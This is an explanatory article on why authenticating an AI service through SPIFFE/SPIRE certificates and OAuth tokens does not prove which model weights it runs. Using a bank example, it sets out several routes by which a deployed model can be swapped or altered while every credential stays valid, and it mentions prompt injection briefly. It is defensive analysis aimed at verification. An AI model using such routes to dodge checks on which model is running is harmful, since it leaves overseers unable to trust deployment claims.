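# Model identity and workload identity in AI deployment: why authenticating a service does not verify the model inside it

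## What is the difference between a workload's identity and a model's identity?

A trained AI model consists of weights, which are numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Weights do nothing on their own, so to offer a model to users, an operator runs a program that loads the weights into memory and answers requests over a network. Anyone who relies on the answers may want to know which program is answering and who controls it. Engineers call this workload identity and have mature standards for proving it. The same person may also want to know which weights the program has loaded. This is model identity, and methods for proving it are far less developed.

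### How a model reaches its users

A developer stores a model's weights as files, alongside a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model reads. An inference server, such as the widely used open-source vLLM, loads those files and computes the answers. Operators usually package the server and its libraries in a container, so that it runs the same way on different machines. A gateway often sits in front of the container, accepting requests from outside and routing each one to the right internal service. The client has only a network address (the endpoint) and a model name, which it includes in each request.

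An operator can replace each of these parts without changing the others. For example, the launch command in Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* specifies a container image (version 3.2 of Red Hat's vLLM package) and, in a separate argument, the model to load (an 8-bit version of a one-billion-parameter Llama model). The same image would also start with a different model in that argument. Some operators build the weights into the image, but they don't have to.

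The operator can also choose the model name that clients see. In vLLM, this name can be set separately from the model the server loads, according to a forum thread titled "served-model-name" and "model". This is useful because applications can keep using one name while the operator upgrades the model behind it, but it also means that the name alone does not show which model is running. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) observe in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that public model names work for routing requests but do not fix which system a safety claim is about.

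File paths are also poor evidence of a model's identity. *Native Dual Pools or Shared Paging?* (2026), a study of how inference servers organise memory, reports results for Falcon-H1-7B-Instruct. Only one group of its runs has an explicit link to a frozen copy of the model and a hash of the tokenizer. For the other runs, the study warns that reusing the same local path does not show which copy was on the disk at the time.

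### Naming the workload

Authentication means checking a claim about who somebody is. When one program authenticates to another, it usually presents a credential, which is a signed document containing its name. The other program checks the signature and, in stronger schemes, asks for proof that the presenter holds the matching private key.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for naming workloads, defines a workload as one piece of software deployed for one purpose and with "a particular configuration". Many copies can run at once. In *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture*, a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig (2026) distinguish the workload from the workload instance, which is one running copy and may exist for a fraction of a second. A workload identity is a name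 for the workload, together with a credential that lets others verify the name.

Consider an invented example. A bank runs a service that reads loan contracts and flags unusual clauses for a human reviewer. The service has this SPIFFE ID:

`spiffe://bank.example/ns/prod/sa/review`

`bank.example` is the trust domain, meaning the organisation or environment whose root keys authenticate the name. The rest is a path that the bank chose. It follows a common convention for Kubernetes, which is software for running containers across a group of machines. `ns/prod` means the namespace "prod", and `sa/review` means the service account "review". KubeDojo's tutorial *Workload Identity with SPIFFE/SPIRE* uses the same format to name a payments service.

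The name is carried in an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), a short-lived signed credential. In the bank's case, the SVID comes from a server called SPIRE. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains that SPIRE keeps a registry of names and the conditions to verify before issuing each one. The bank's loan system checks the SVID before it accepts a review. This makes the loan system the relying party, which decides whether to trust the service based on the evidence presented.

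Nothing in the string refers to a model. SPIFFE's definition of a workload includes the phrase "a particular configuration", so the bank could treat a service with other weights as a different workload and give it a different name. Salowey and colleagues let each trust domain decide what its identifiers stand for, and require relying parties to interpret them accordingly. The bank could also include a model version in the path. But unless something checked the weights before the credential was issued, the version would only be a label that someone at the bank had assigned, and its accuracy would depend on people maintaining it.

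### Naming the model

Before launch, the bank's risk team tested and approved one model, M, whose weights the developer had published in 16-bit precision. The team recorded M's weights digest. A digest is the output of a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which reduces files of any size to a 256-bit string. Changing any bit of the files gives a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same digest. M is now the bank's enrolled model, meaning the approved model whose reference the bank recorded for later comparison. The claimed model is the one the operator says is running, and the served model is the one that computes the answer. Model identity is which trained weights are computing the output, under a stated standard of sameness.

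Ristea and Mavroudis give a formal account of what a digest does that a name does not. Let I be a set of identifiers and S the set of possible system configurations. A resolution is a mapping

r: I → S ∪ {⊥}

where ⊥ covers identifiers that lead nowhere. An identifier i is stable over a context C (a period of time, a region, a group of users) if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every observation c in C. Stability therefore belongs to the identifier, the resolution and the context together, and never to the identifier alone. Their examples come from Git, the version-control system. A commit hash is stable by construction, because Git computes it from the content. A branch name is unstable by design, because it moves on to newer commits.

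A weights digest works like a commit hash, and a public model name works much like a branch. The bank's SPIFFE ID can consistently identify the service without consistently identifying the weights it runs.

A digest identifies files, but it doesn't show that the server loaded them. It is also useful only to someone who can obtain the files or trustworthy evidence about them. Customers of a closed model can't hash its weights, because the developer keeps them secret. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, lists verifying a closed model's identity at production scale and with low overhead as an open problem.

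### Four kinds of non-human identity

An AI service contains other things that need names besides weights and workloads. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish four kinds of non-human identity and argue that conflating them leads to mismatched solutions.

| Kind | What it names | What carries it | What makes it change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained artifact: weights, architecture, training history | Hash of the weights; model card | Retraining |
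| Agent | A configured deployment: system prompt, persona, permitted tools | Agent card; hash of the system prompt | A new session or task, or an edit to the prompt or tools |
| Workload | A running process, container or service instance | SVID, as an X.509 certificate or a JSON Web Token | The start or end of an instance; renewal of the credential |
| Delegated | Authority that a person or organisation has granted | OAuth token, or a token with a claim that names the actor | Expiry, or the end of the grant |

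A system prompt is the instruction an operator places before every conversation, and OAuth is a standard for giving software limited permission to act on someone's behalf. At the bank, M is the model. The agent is M together with the system prompt telling it to flag unusual clauses and its access to the contract archive. The SPIFFE ID identifies the workload, and a token recording which loan officer requested the review carries the delegated identity. If the bank rewrites the system prompt, it changes the agent but not the model. If it also uses M in a customer chatbot, it has two agents that use the same model.

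Otsuka and colleagues say that delegated identity, the fourth row, "is not a peer type", because a model, an agent or a workload can each carry a grant. In the model row, the model card is a document in which a developer describes training data, intended use and test results, but it offers no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches the description. The hash is stronger evidence, but the taxonomy overstates its stability by describing models as "stable until retrained". An operator can change a model's files, and therefore its hash, in an afternoon by rounding the weights, without retraining.

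*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, defines an agent as a workload that repeatedly calls a large language model and a set of tools, which combines two rows of the table. The IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted the draft and continues it under a new name. The agent receives exactly one workload identifier. The draft's diagram shows the language model as a separate component, and the agent uses its credentials to authenticate itself to that component, much as it would to a database. The model's endpoint may prove its own identity in return, but that is also a workload identity.

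Otsuka and colleagues write that every current mechanism authenticates the "container" of identity and not the "content". They use "content" to include the model's weights, the system prompt, and the intent behind the agent's next action. Their claim fits deployed systems better than proposed designs, since they also describe a proposed framework that writes a hash of the model's parameters into an agent's identity document.

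*Agent Identity Is Not Model Identity*, a technical note by Coslett (2026), most directly states the narrower distinction between the software and the network that computes. Coslett writes that deployment stacks authenticate artifacts, credentials and agents but do not verify which neural network is computing at the moment of use. He published the note himself on Zenodo, an open repository. His company, Fall Risk AI, holds the copyright and has four patent applications pending, so he has a commercial interest in the gap. In a companion note, he reports a measured substitution under valid credentials.

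The distinction follows from the launch command above, where image and model are separate arguments, so it does not depend on him. NHI Mgmt Group, an industry group concerned with non-human identities, also separates "identity assurance" from "artefact assurance", and warns that a valid principal can still run a swapped or downgraded model.

### When two models count as the same

Whether the bank's service is running M depends on what counts as the same model. At least four rules for deciding this are in use, and they give different answers.

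A digest identifies a model by its exact weights, bit for bit, regardless of context. For Otsuka and colleagues, two deployments of the same weights have one model-level identity even if they behave differently.

Operators often round a model's 16-bit weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, a step called quantisation. The model keeps its architecture and most of its behaviour, but the stored numbers change, and so does their digest.

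A service can run the same weights with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for a task. In the common LoRA method, a layer with weight matrix W computes (W + BA)x instead of Wx, where B and A are thin matrices that hold far fewer numbers than W. vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* documentation lists LoRA modules as an option of the launch command. The adapter doesn't change the files that contain W, so their digest still matches even though the outputs may differ substantially.

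**Equivalent behaviour.** Two models count as the same if a chosen set of tests cannot tell their answers apart. The evidence comes from outside the machine running the model. Cisco describes a study of model lineage in which one method examined the released weights and the other examined how the models behaved when they ran. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) identifies the models behind coding agents from the agents' local execution records. It treats its results as behavioural evidence about a provider's claim, not as attestation of the remote weights.

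Suppose the bank's service loads M rounded to 4 bits. The digest check reports a different model, but the test described in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) would treat the service as honest. The test's "enrolled identities" consist of a model family and a parameter count, so switching from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen counts as a substitution, but switching to an 8-bit or 4-bit copy of the same Llama does not.

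Neither check is wrong. The looser rule is enough for a customer who fears that a provider is passing off a small model as a large one. A bank that measured M's error rates on loan contracts at 16 bits needs the stricter rule, because it has no measurements for the 4-bit copy. Read literally, the looser rule would also accept a version of M retrained to ignore certain clauses, because the retraining would not change the model's family or size.

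| What the service loads | Digest of M's weight files | Family and size | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of M | Same | Same | Same, given the same prompt and settings |
| M rounded to 4 bits | Different | Same | Depends on how sensitive the tests are |
| M with a LoRA adapter | Same, if the digest leaves out the adapter | Same | Likely to differ on the adapter's task |
| A smaller model from M's family | Different | Different | Likely to differ |

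Some identifications are coarser still and establish a model's family but not its checkpoint, the particular saved set of weights. In August 2026 an anonymous model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) attributed it to the GLM-5.3 line of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, partly because the model split text into tokens exactly as other GLM models do. Six days after the launch, the company confirmed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. The attribution was right about the family, but the model combined the old tokenizer with an entirely new architecture, so the study claims to have established only the family.

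The bank has approved one checkpoint, so it adopts the strict rule. It records a digest of M's weight files, tokenizer and configuration, and notes that M runs without an adapter. Under this rule, a 4-bit copy of M counts as a different model, however good its answers look, until the risk team has tested it.

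## What does a SPIFFE credential or an OAuth token prove?

A SPIFFE credential proves that an authority in a trust domain assigned a name to a running process after other software examined the process and its machine. An OAuth token proves that the authorization server that issued it granted certain permissions for a limited time. Neither proves anything about a model's weights, because issuing these credentials doesn't normally involve reading the weights.

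### How the review service gets its certificate

SPIRE consists of a central server, which signs SVIDs, and an agent on each machine. A SPIRE agent is a background program, not an AI agent. Before the server relies on a SPIRE agent, it has to establish which machine the agent is running on, a step called node attestation.

If the bank rents its machines from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the SPIRE agent fetches an identity document that AWS has signed for that machine. It sends the document to the server over TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and uses a preinstalled bundle of root certificates to check that it has reached the right server. According to SPIFFE, the server then asks AWS to validate the document and can look up more facts about the machine, such as its tags. The server then issues an SVID to the SPIRE agent itself, which uses it to authenticate and download the registration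 entries for its machine.

A registration entry is the rule that connects a process to a name. According to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, it contains a SPIFFE ID, one or more selectors and a parent ID. A selector is a property that SPIRE looks for in a process, and the parent ID ties the entry to particular machines. An administrator at the bank might write this entry:

```
SPIFFE ID:  spiffe://bank.example/ns/prod/sa/review
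Parent ID:  spiffe://bank.example/node/gpu-7
Selectors:  k8s:ns:prod
            k8s:sa:review
```

The two selectors correspond to the namespace and service account in the name.

When the review service starts, it calls the Workload API, an interface that the SPIRE agent provides on the same machine. The service presents no password or key, since a new process has no credential yet. SPIFFE rules out direct authentication of callers at this interface, so the SPIRE agent has to identify them by other means. The service requests an X.509 certificate, the type that TLS uses, by sending an empty message, so it doesn't state its name or describe what it is running.

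The SPIRE agent instead gets its information from the operating system, which reports the caller's process number and user account. Plug-ins use these to look up further properties. A SPIFFE guide from the vendor Evertrust lists the Kubernetes pod (a group of containers that run together), the service account, the digest of the container image and a hash of the program file. Checking the image digest is a possible remedy, since it would also cover the weights if the bank had built them into the image. The bank's entry uses only the namespace and service account, and both match, so the process is entitled to the name.

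The server signs the certificate, and the SPIRE agent passes it to the service along with the matching private key and the trust domain's root certificates. The service keeps the connection open to receive a new certificate when SPIRE replaces the old one, and SPIRE does not open M's weight files in any of these steps.

### What the loan system learns from the certificate

The loan system and the review service communicate over mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. The loan system first checks that a chain of signatures connects the review service's certificate to a root that it trusts for `bank.example`. SPIFFE's *X509-SVID* also requires that the certificate identify a workload, that it not be usable for signing other certificates, and that it contain exactly one URI, which must begin with `spiffe` and include a path. During the handshake, the review service also signs fresh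 data with its private key, and the loan system verifies that signature with the public key in the certificate.

If every check succeeds, the loan system has verified that the other side holds the private key for a certificate that the bank's authority issued to `ns/prod/sa/review`. It can then look up whether a service with that name may submit reviews.

This conclusion depends on the root certificates as well as the name. SPIFFE has no central registry of trust domains, so anyone can set up a domain called `bank.example`. But an impostor's domain would have different root keys, so the loan system would reject its certificates.

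SPIFFE warns that statements in an SVID are generally true when the authority issues it but may no longer be true when somebody relies on it. A workload's name and region rarely change while it runs, whereas group memberships and access policies often do. The standard advises operators to leave out any statement if they aren't sure how quickly it could change. Correcting a statement takes time, because every SVID that contains the old version must first expire.

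### How an SVID becomes an OAuth token

Suppose the bank also wants a model hosted by OpenAI to give a second opinion on some clauses. The review service could use a permanent API key, a secret string that identifies the customer. An OpenAI guide describes how the service could instead exchange a SPIFFE credential for a temporary access token.

This exchange uses a JWT-SVID. A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a short signed text made up of named fields, or claims. The review service calls the Workload API again and specifies an audience, which is the recipient it wants the token for. The SPIRE agent identifies the process as before and returns a token with these claims:

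- `iss` (issuer) is the address of the bank's SPIRE token issuer.
- `sub` (subject) is the service's SPIFFE ID.
- `aud` (audience) is the value that the bank and OpenAI have agreed on for this purpose.
- `iat` (issued at) and `exp` (expires) are the times between which the token is valid. They are 300 seconds apart in OpenAI's example.

The bank has already told OpenAI which issuer and audience to accept, and which SPIFFE ID corresponds to which service account at OpenAI. When the token arrives, OpenAI compares `iss` and `aud` with these settings. It uses a key identifier in the token's header to select the public key, verifies the signature and checks the times. Finally it looks for a service account mapped to the value of `sub`. If it finds one, it issues an access token, which can't outlast the JWT-SVID. The bank's administrator can limit the access token to certain permissions, such as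 `api.model.request`.

The review service then sends its question with the access token. The model name first appears in this request, as an ordinary argument. Four of the five sample programs in OpenAI's guide specify `gpt-5.6-terra`, and the fifth specifies GPT-4.1 mini. All five obtain their access tokens the same way, because the token exchange doesn't depend on which model the customer wants.

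The exchange identifies the bank's workload to OpenAI. OpenAI's ordinary TLS certificate shows the bank that it has reached OpenAI's endpoint, but the bank receives no signed evidence of which weights OpenAI loaded to answer a request for `gpt-5.6-terra`. The guide contains no promise of such evidence, since its purpose is to let OpenAI control access without permanent keys.

### Why proof of possession is stronger than a bearer token

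A JWT-SVID is a bearer token, so anyone with a copy can use it. If the review service wrote the token to a log, a thief who read the log within five minutes could exchange the token for access to the bank's OpenAI account. OpenAI recommends short lifetimes for this reason.

An X.509-SVID is safer to expose because a thief who copies the certificate can't complete a TLS handshake without the private key. The service proves that it has the key by signing fresh data each time, so a recording of an earlier handshake doesn't help either. The thief would have to steal the key or take control of the service.

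Mutual TLS only covers a single connection. If a gateway stands between the loan system and the review service, the loan system's connection ends at the gateway, which opens another one to the service. Kasselman and colleagues describe two methods from the IETF's workload identity group, WIMSE, that keep the proof attached to the message:

- **Workload Proof Token.** The workload has an identity token that links its name to a public key. For each message, it uses the private key to sign a second token, which contains the audience, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the identity token.
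- **HTTP Message Signatures.** The workload signs parts of the web request itself, including the method, the target and a digest of the content. It can also sign its responses.

Both methods still work when a message passes through a gateway, but an attacker might capture a signed message and send it again. Receivers therefore need to enforce short lifetimes, check each message's intended audience and record the unique numbers they have already seen. OAuth has a comparable mechanism, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties an access token to a key. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends DPoP as a protection against token theft.

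All of these methods prove control of a key. If the review service signed its responses, the bank could show that a particular review came from the service and that nobody had altered it on the way. The signature would be just as valid no matter which model wrote the review.

### What workload identity prevents

Static API keys have several weaknesses that workload identity avoids. NIST notes that developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one can call the service. The keys also tend to grant broad access. Kasselman and colleagues consider them unsuitable for AI agents, partly because the keys are hard to replace.

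With the SPIFFE exchange, the bank has no permanent OpenAI key to store or lose, and a stolen token soon expires. Another program on the same machine can't obtain the review service's name unless it also matches the selectors. An outside server can't pass itself off to the loan system as the review service. This last protection also matters for model identity, because an attacker can't simply set up a separate server with a different model and have the loan system accept its answers.

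These protections depend on careful configuration. OpenAI warns customers to restrict access to the Workload API, since any process that can fetch a workload's JWT-SVID can try to exchange it. It also recommends matching exact SPIFFE IDs. If the bank configured OpenAI to accept any SPIFFE ID that begins with `spiffe://bank.example/ns/prod/sa/`, any production service with a matching ID could obtain an access token.

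### What each field asserts

The table below lists the fields in these credentials. The X.509 fields come mainly from SPIFFE, and the access-token claims from Kasselman and colleagues. The last column shows when someone establishes that the assertion is true or compares it with their own records.

| Credential | Field | What it asserts | Who vouches for it | Time of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
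| X.509-SVID | URI in the Subject Alternative Name | The workload's SPIFFE ID | The trust domain's authority, based on the SPIRE agent's inspection | Before issuance |
| X.509-SVID | Public key | Which key belongs to the workload | The trust domain's authority | Every handshake, when the workload proves that it has the private key |
| X.509-SVID | Validity dates | When relying parties may accept the certificate | The trust domain's authority | On receipt |
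| X.509-SVID | Basic constraints | Whether the certificate can sign others, and how long a chain may be | The trust domain's authority | On receipt |
| X.509-SVID (signing certificates only) | Name constraints | Which trust domains the signer may issue names in | The authority that certified the signer | On receipt, if the software supports it |
| X.509-SVID | Key usage and extended key usage | What the key is for, such as signing or authenticating a server | The trust domain's authority | On receipt |
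| JWT-SVID | `alg` and `kid` (header) | Which algorithm and key to use for the signature | The issuer | On receipt |
| JWT-SVID | `iss` | Who issued the token | The issuer | On receipt, against the recipient's settings |
| JWT-SVID | `sub` | The workload's SPIFFE ID | The issuer, based on the SPIRE agent's inspection | Before issuance |
| JWT-SVID | `aud` | Which recipient the token is for | The issuer, at the workload's request | On receipt |
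| JWT-SVID | `iat` and `exp` | When the token is valid | The issuer | On receipt |
| OAuth access token | `client_id` | Which software obtained the token | The authorization server | Before issuance |
| OAuth access token | `sub` | The user or system that the software acts for, if there is one | The authorization server | Before issuance |
| OAuth access token | `aud` and `exp` | Where and until when the token is valid | The authorization server | On receipt |
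| OAuth access token | `scope` | What the holder may do | The authorization server, under its own policy | Before issuance |
| Workload Proof Token | `aud`, `exp` and `jti` | The recipient, the expiry time and a unique number | The workload, with its own key | Every message |
| Workload Proof Token | `wth` | Which identity token the proof belongs to | The workload, with its own key | Every message |

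Each credential also has a signature, which lets the recipient detect any change to the fields. The access-token rows describe tokens in JWT format, but some authorization servers issue tokens that only they can read. The recipient of such a token asks the server what the token permits.

None of these fields describes weights. The closest is the SPIFFE ID, whose path could include a model version as an unchecked label.

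The bank could also add a field of its own, since a JWT-SVID can contain arbitrary extra claims. Suppose it added one called `weights_digest`. SPIFFE lists four concerns about any statement in an SVID, and all of them would apply:

- **Accuracy over time.** The digest might be right when SPIRE issued the token but wrong a minute later, if the service had loaded another model.
- **Scope.** The bank's authority can make statements about workloads in its own trust domain. It has no standing to describe the model behind OpenAI's endpoint.
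- **Interpretation.** The loan system would need to know whether the digest included the tokenizer, the configuration and any adapter.
- **Truth.** The claim would be worth no more than the check behind it. If SPIRE copied the digest from a settings file, the signature would prove only that the file had contained that value.

A standard name for the field would make it easier to interpret, but the other concerns would remain because they depend on who examined the weights and when.

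### Do the standards for AI agents ask which model is running?

Several standards groups are now applying workload identity to AI agents. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues treats an agent as a workload and sets out an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). AIMS has layers for identifiers, credentials, credential issuance, authentication, authorization and monitoring, with policy and compliance alongside them.

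The March 2026 draft by Kasselman and colleagues also had a separate layer for attestation. An agent would have to provide evidence of what it was, how it was started and the conditions it was running under, which the issuer would use to decide whether to grant a credential. Possible evidence included hardware attestation, measurements of the software and records of its origin. By July, Kasselman and colleagues had removed this layer and made its function part of issuing credentials, under the name "posture assessment". The examples of evidence are similar, but the draft now explicitly doesn't require any particular mechanism.

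The July version also forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials. This protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, for example to make it reveal a secret. The rule treats any model the agent uses as a risk to the credentials.

Neither version requires operators to identify which weights are running. The minimum audit record covers the agent, the user, the resource, the action, the decision and the time, along with any risk assessment or later withdrawal of access, but it has no entry for a model version. The drafts state that a complete audit needs "stable, verifiable identifiers" for language models, agents, users and tools, but they specify an identifier only for the agent. An operator could satisfy the wording by naming only the model's endpoint.

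AIMS allows evidence about the model. A credential may contain attestation evidence, and an organisation could issue credentials only after hardware attestation. That would be the organisation's own policy, since the draft does not require attestation to cover the model's weights.

The July version was the last under the draft's original name, according to the Kasselman and colleagues entry in the IETF's document register. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS to platforms that run many agents for each customer. Carleton works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In his August draft, the platform gives each agent an opaque identifier that it never reassigns, and signs a JWT that the agent exchanges for an access token. This identifier contains no readable description, so a relying party would need another source to learn which model the agent uses.

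The US government's work has a similar focus. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a possible NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The standards under consideration include SPIFFE, SPIRE and OAuth. Booth and colleagues ask the public what metadata an agent's identity needs, whether that metadata should change with each task, and whether to tie the identity to specific hardware or software.

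The paper doesn't mention including a weights digest in the metadata, though a respondent could reasonably have suggested it. It proposes tracking where prompts and input data come from, but nothing similar for the model that processes them. Booth and colleagues also limit the first phase to agents inside enterprises, where the organisation has more control, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later.

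NIST's *Back to the Future* post draws on public comments on the paper and raises concerns about shared credentials, long-lived keys, excessive permissions, agents that run under a person's own account, and people who approve requests without reading them. NIST recommends giving every agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the user or system that operates it. The post doesn't discuss how to verify which model the agent is using.

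## How can the model change while every credential stays valid?

A workload's credential depends only on the properties the issuer checked. If the issuer didn't check the weights, an operator can load a different model and the service will keep its name, certificate and access. The bank's review service could change models in at least four ways without failing an identity check. The main exception is a service whose weights are inside its container image, because SPIRE can refuse to issue a credential to a workload running any other image.

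### Why two models can have equivalent credentials

Describe a running service as a pair (x, θ), where θ is the weights it has loaded and x is everything else about it, such as its machine, its image and its user account. SPIRE's plug-ins examine the process and produce a set of selectors, S(x, θ). A registration entry contains a name and a set E of required selectors. According to Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, SPIRE issues the name if the required selectors are a subset of those it found:

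E ⊆ S(x, θ)

Suppose the plug-ins never read the weights. Then S(x, θ₁) = S(x, θ₂) for any two models, so the entry matches both services or neither. The two credentials would have different keys and dates, but so would the credentials of two identical copies of M. The loan system checks the name, signatures, dates and possession of the key. These checks give the same result for both services, so the system must accept both or reject both.

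A valid credential is equally likely whichever of the two models the service has loaded, so seeing one doesn't change the odds between them. It can still give the loan system some reason to expect M, because it rules out a stranger's server and the bank may almost always run M under this name. But that expectation depends on how reliable the bank's deployment process is.

Unit 42 published the 16 selectors that SPIRE's Kubernetes plug-in collected for one pod in a test cluster. They covered the namespace, service account, machine, pod name and number, labels, owner, container name, and the container image's tag and digest. The Unix plug-in added user and group numbers. None of these selectors described the contents of files mounted from outside the pod, where operators often keep model weights.

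One of the labels was a hash that Kubernetes computes from the pod's template. The template includes launch arguments and the locations of mounted files, so an entry that required this hash would stop matching if someone changed the model argument, but also after every routine edit to the template. It would still match if someone put different weights at the same location.

Adding a label such as `model: M` and requiring that instead would not let the bank verify the model, because whoever deploys the pod writes the label and nothing compares it with the weights. *Solving the Bottom Turtle* (Feldman, Fox and colleagues, 2020), a handbook on SPIFFE and SPIRE, warns that a selector is insecure if the workload can manipulate its value.

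The problem gets worse when an entry requires fewer selectors. The bank's entry leaves out the image digest, so the service could run a different image and still receive the same name.

The same limitation applies to authentication in general. The IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), a draft on adding remote attestation to secure connections, notes that authenticating a machine gives no assurance about the state of its software. A compromised server can still present a valid certificate. A separate individual draft submitted to the IETF extends this point to models, claiming that existing authorization frameworks for agents don't address an operator replacing one model with another. That draft also advertises a hosted service based on its proposed remedy, so its claim to novelty deserves some caution.

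### Four routes in the bank's service

Suppose the bank stores M's files on a shared disk, and the review service's container mounts them at `/models/review`.

An engineer who needs to free up GPU memory replaces the files with a 4-bit copy of M at the same path. The service keeps using the original weights in memory until it next restarts, when it loads the 4-bit copy. The new pod has a new name and number, as it would after any restart, but the bank's entry doesn't require a particular name or number. The namespace, service account and image digest all match. The hash of the program file also matches, because SPIRE's `unix:sha256` selector covers the workload's binary and not the data it reads. The service gets its SVID, and the loan system accepts its reviews.

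Before the restart, a hash of the files on disk would match the 4-bit copy while the original M was still producing the answers, so the bank would wrongly conclude that the copy was in use.

The operator might instead load new weights or an adapter into the running service, if the server software allows it. The process, pod and container stay the same, so even an entry that required every selector on Unit 42's list would still match. The existing SVID remains valid, and the service can still renew it. An adapter also leaves M's own files unchanged, so their digest still matches. A check of the weights at startup would miss either change, because it happens later.

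The operator can also repoint a model alias, the name that clients put in their requests. The loan system might request `contract-review`, which the server currently maps to M. If the operator maps it to a smaller model, the loan system's requests stay the same and its logs still contain the approved name. Outside the bank, OpenAI could point `gpt-5.6-terra` at different weights, and the review service's access token and OpenAI's TLS certificate would both remain valid.

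In the fourth route, a gateway holds the credential. Feldman and colleagues recommend placing a SPIFFE-aware proxy in front of an application that is too costly to modify. The proxy obtains the SVID and handles mutual TLS, so the application doesn't need its own credential. Traffic between the two stays local if the proxy runs beside the application; otherwise, the operator has to secure that connection separately.

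Suppose a gateway holds the name `ns/prod/sa/review`, and someone edits its routing rule to send contracts to a cheaper model at another company. SPIRE examined the gateway, which hasn't changed. The gateway still has the private key, so it can complete the handshake and sign responses that the loan system will accept. The bank could require every backend to authenticate to the gateway with its own SVID. This would block the outside company, but an approved backend could still load different weights in one of the other ways.

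The table shows which checks would still pass. The last column assumes that the bank hashed M's weight files when the service started.

| Change | Namespace and service account | Image digest | Mutual TLS | Digest taken at startup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced files, followed by a restart | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fails |
| Different weights loaded into the running service | Pass | Pass | Pass | Passes, but is out of date |
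| Adapter added to the running service | Pass | Pass | Pass | Passes |
| Alias pointed at another model on the same server | Pass | Pass | Pass | Passes for M, which no longer answers |
| Gateway sends requests to another backend | Pass for the gateway | Pass for the gateway | Pass with the gateway | Passes for the old backend |

None of these changes requires an attacker. An engineer could make any of them to save money, fix a fault or upgrade the service. Documented cases include both mistakes and deliberate swaps.

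### A test on a live endpoint

Coslett tested the argument in *Measured Model Substitution Under Valid Agent Credentials* (2026), the companion note to *Agent Identity Is Not Model Identity*. He ran three substitution scenarios on a live inference endpoint, using real web requests and signed JWTs. Open Policy Agent (OPA), a program that evaluates requests against written rules, made the access decisions.

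Each of the three scenarios included the conventional controls relevant to it. Together, these were workload JWT validation, health checks, gateway process continuity, artifact manifest integrity, and API key authentication. Every control tested remained valid while the model changed.

A health check tests whether a service responds, so a substitute model that responds also passes. A gateway process can keep running while its backend changes. An artifact manifest lists approved files and their hashes, so it can remain correct if those files stay on disk while the server uses others.

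Coslett then added a measurement of the model itself. As a network processes text, each layer passes lists of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. Different models arrange these numbers differently, even for the same text. The measurement examines this arrangement during an ordinary forward pass, which is one run of an input through the network. It detected all three substitutions, and OPA denied the requests. Each check took between 5.7 and 6.7 seconds with the model already loaded on a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU.

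The experiment supports two claims to very different degrees. To show that a model can change under valid credentials, one example is enough, and the result also follows from how the credentials work. The detection rate is a statistical claim, and three trials say little about it. If the measurement misses a fraction p of substitutions, the probability of no misses in three independent trials is (1 − p)³. Setting this to 0.05 gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

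p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

A method that missed 63% of substitutions would still have a 5% chance of catching all three. To bring the upper limit on the miss rate below 5%, Coslett would need 59 trials without a miss. Those trials would also have to resemble the substitutions the bank is worried about, since detecting a model from another family doesn't show that the method can detect a lightly retrained copy of M.

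Coslett's *The Deformation Laws of Neural Identity* (2026) divides a network's identity into three layers that respond differently to changes in the model. The structural layer uses the geometry of the activations, including their size and direction for each token. Coslett reports that this layer is specific to each model but stable under "non-destructive training interventions". That stability would help an investigator recognise a stolen model after someone had modified it, but it could be a weakness for the bank. M with a small adapter might still pass as M, although the bank's strict rule requires the check to reject it.

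Each check takes six seconds, so checking every request would probably be too slow. If the bank ran one check every 300 seconds, the lifetime of the JWT-SVID in OpenAI's example, the checks would use about 2% of one GPU's time. But an operator could then serve another model for almost five minutes between checks.

The measurement also requires access to activations inside the server. The bank can arrange this for its own service, but OpenAI's customers receive only answers. A dishonest provider that ran the measurement itself could use M for the check and another model for customers, unless a separate mechanism ensured that both used the same model.

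Nobody independent appears to have repeated the experiment. This note is also self-published, and Coslett has the same commercial interest in it as in the first. On the forum Hacker News, where he posts as anthonycoslett, he describes his company's runtime model-identity protocol as still "in design". He published the measurements, policy decisions and response codes in machine-readable form, so others can inspect his record of the three runs. The argument for his detector depends on these data, although the gap can be shown without them.

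### What if the weights are inside the container image?

SPIRE can require a particular container image before it issues a name, and this is the strongest objection to the argument. Google Cloud's *Using container image digests in Kubernetes manifests* explains that an image digest identifies an image uniquely and immutably. If the bank built M's weights into the image, any change to them would produce a different digest. The bank could then add a third selector to its registration entry:

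```
Selectors:  k8s:ns:prod
            k8s:sa:review
            k8s:container-image:registry.bank.example/review@sha256:9f2c...
```

A new image built with the 4-bit copy would not match, so SPIRE would not issue the name and the loan system would reject the service. SPIRE would then be checking the weights indirectly, so the general argument wouldn't apply.

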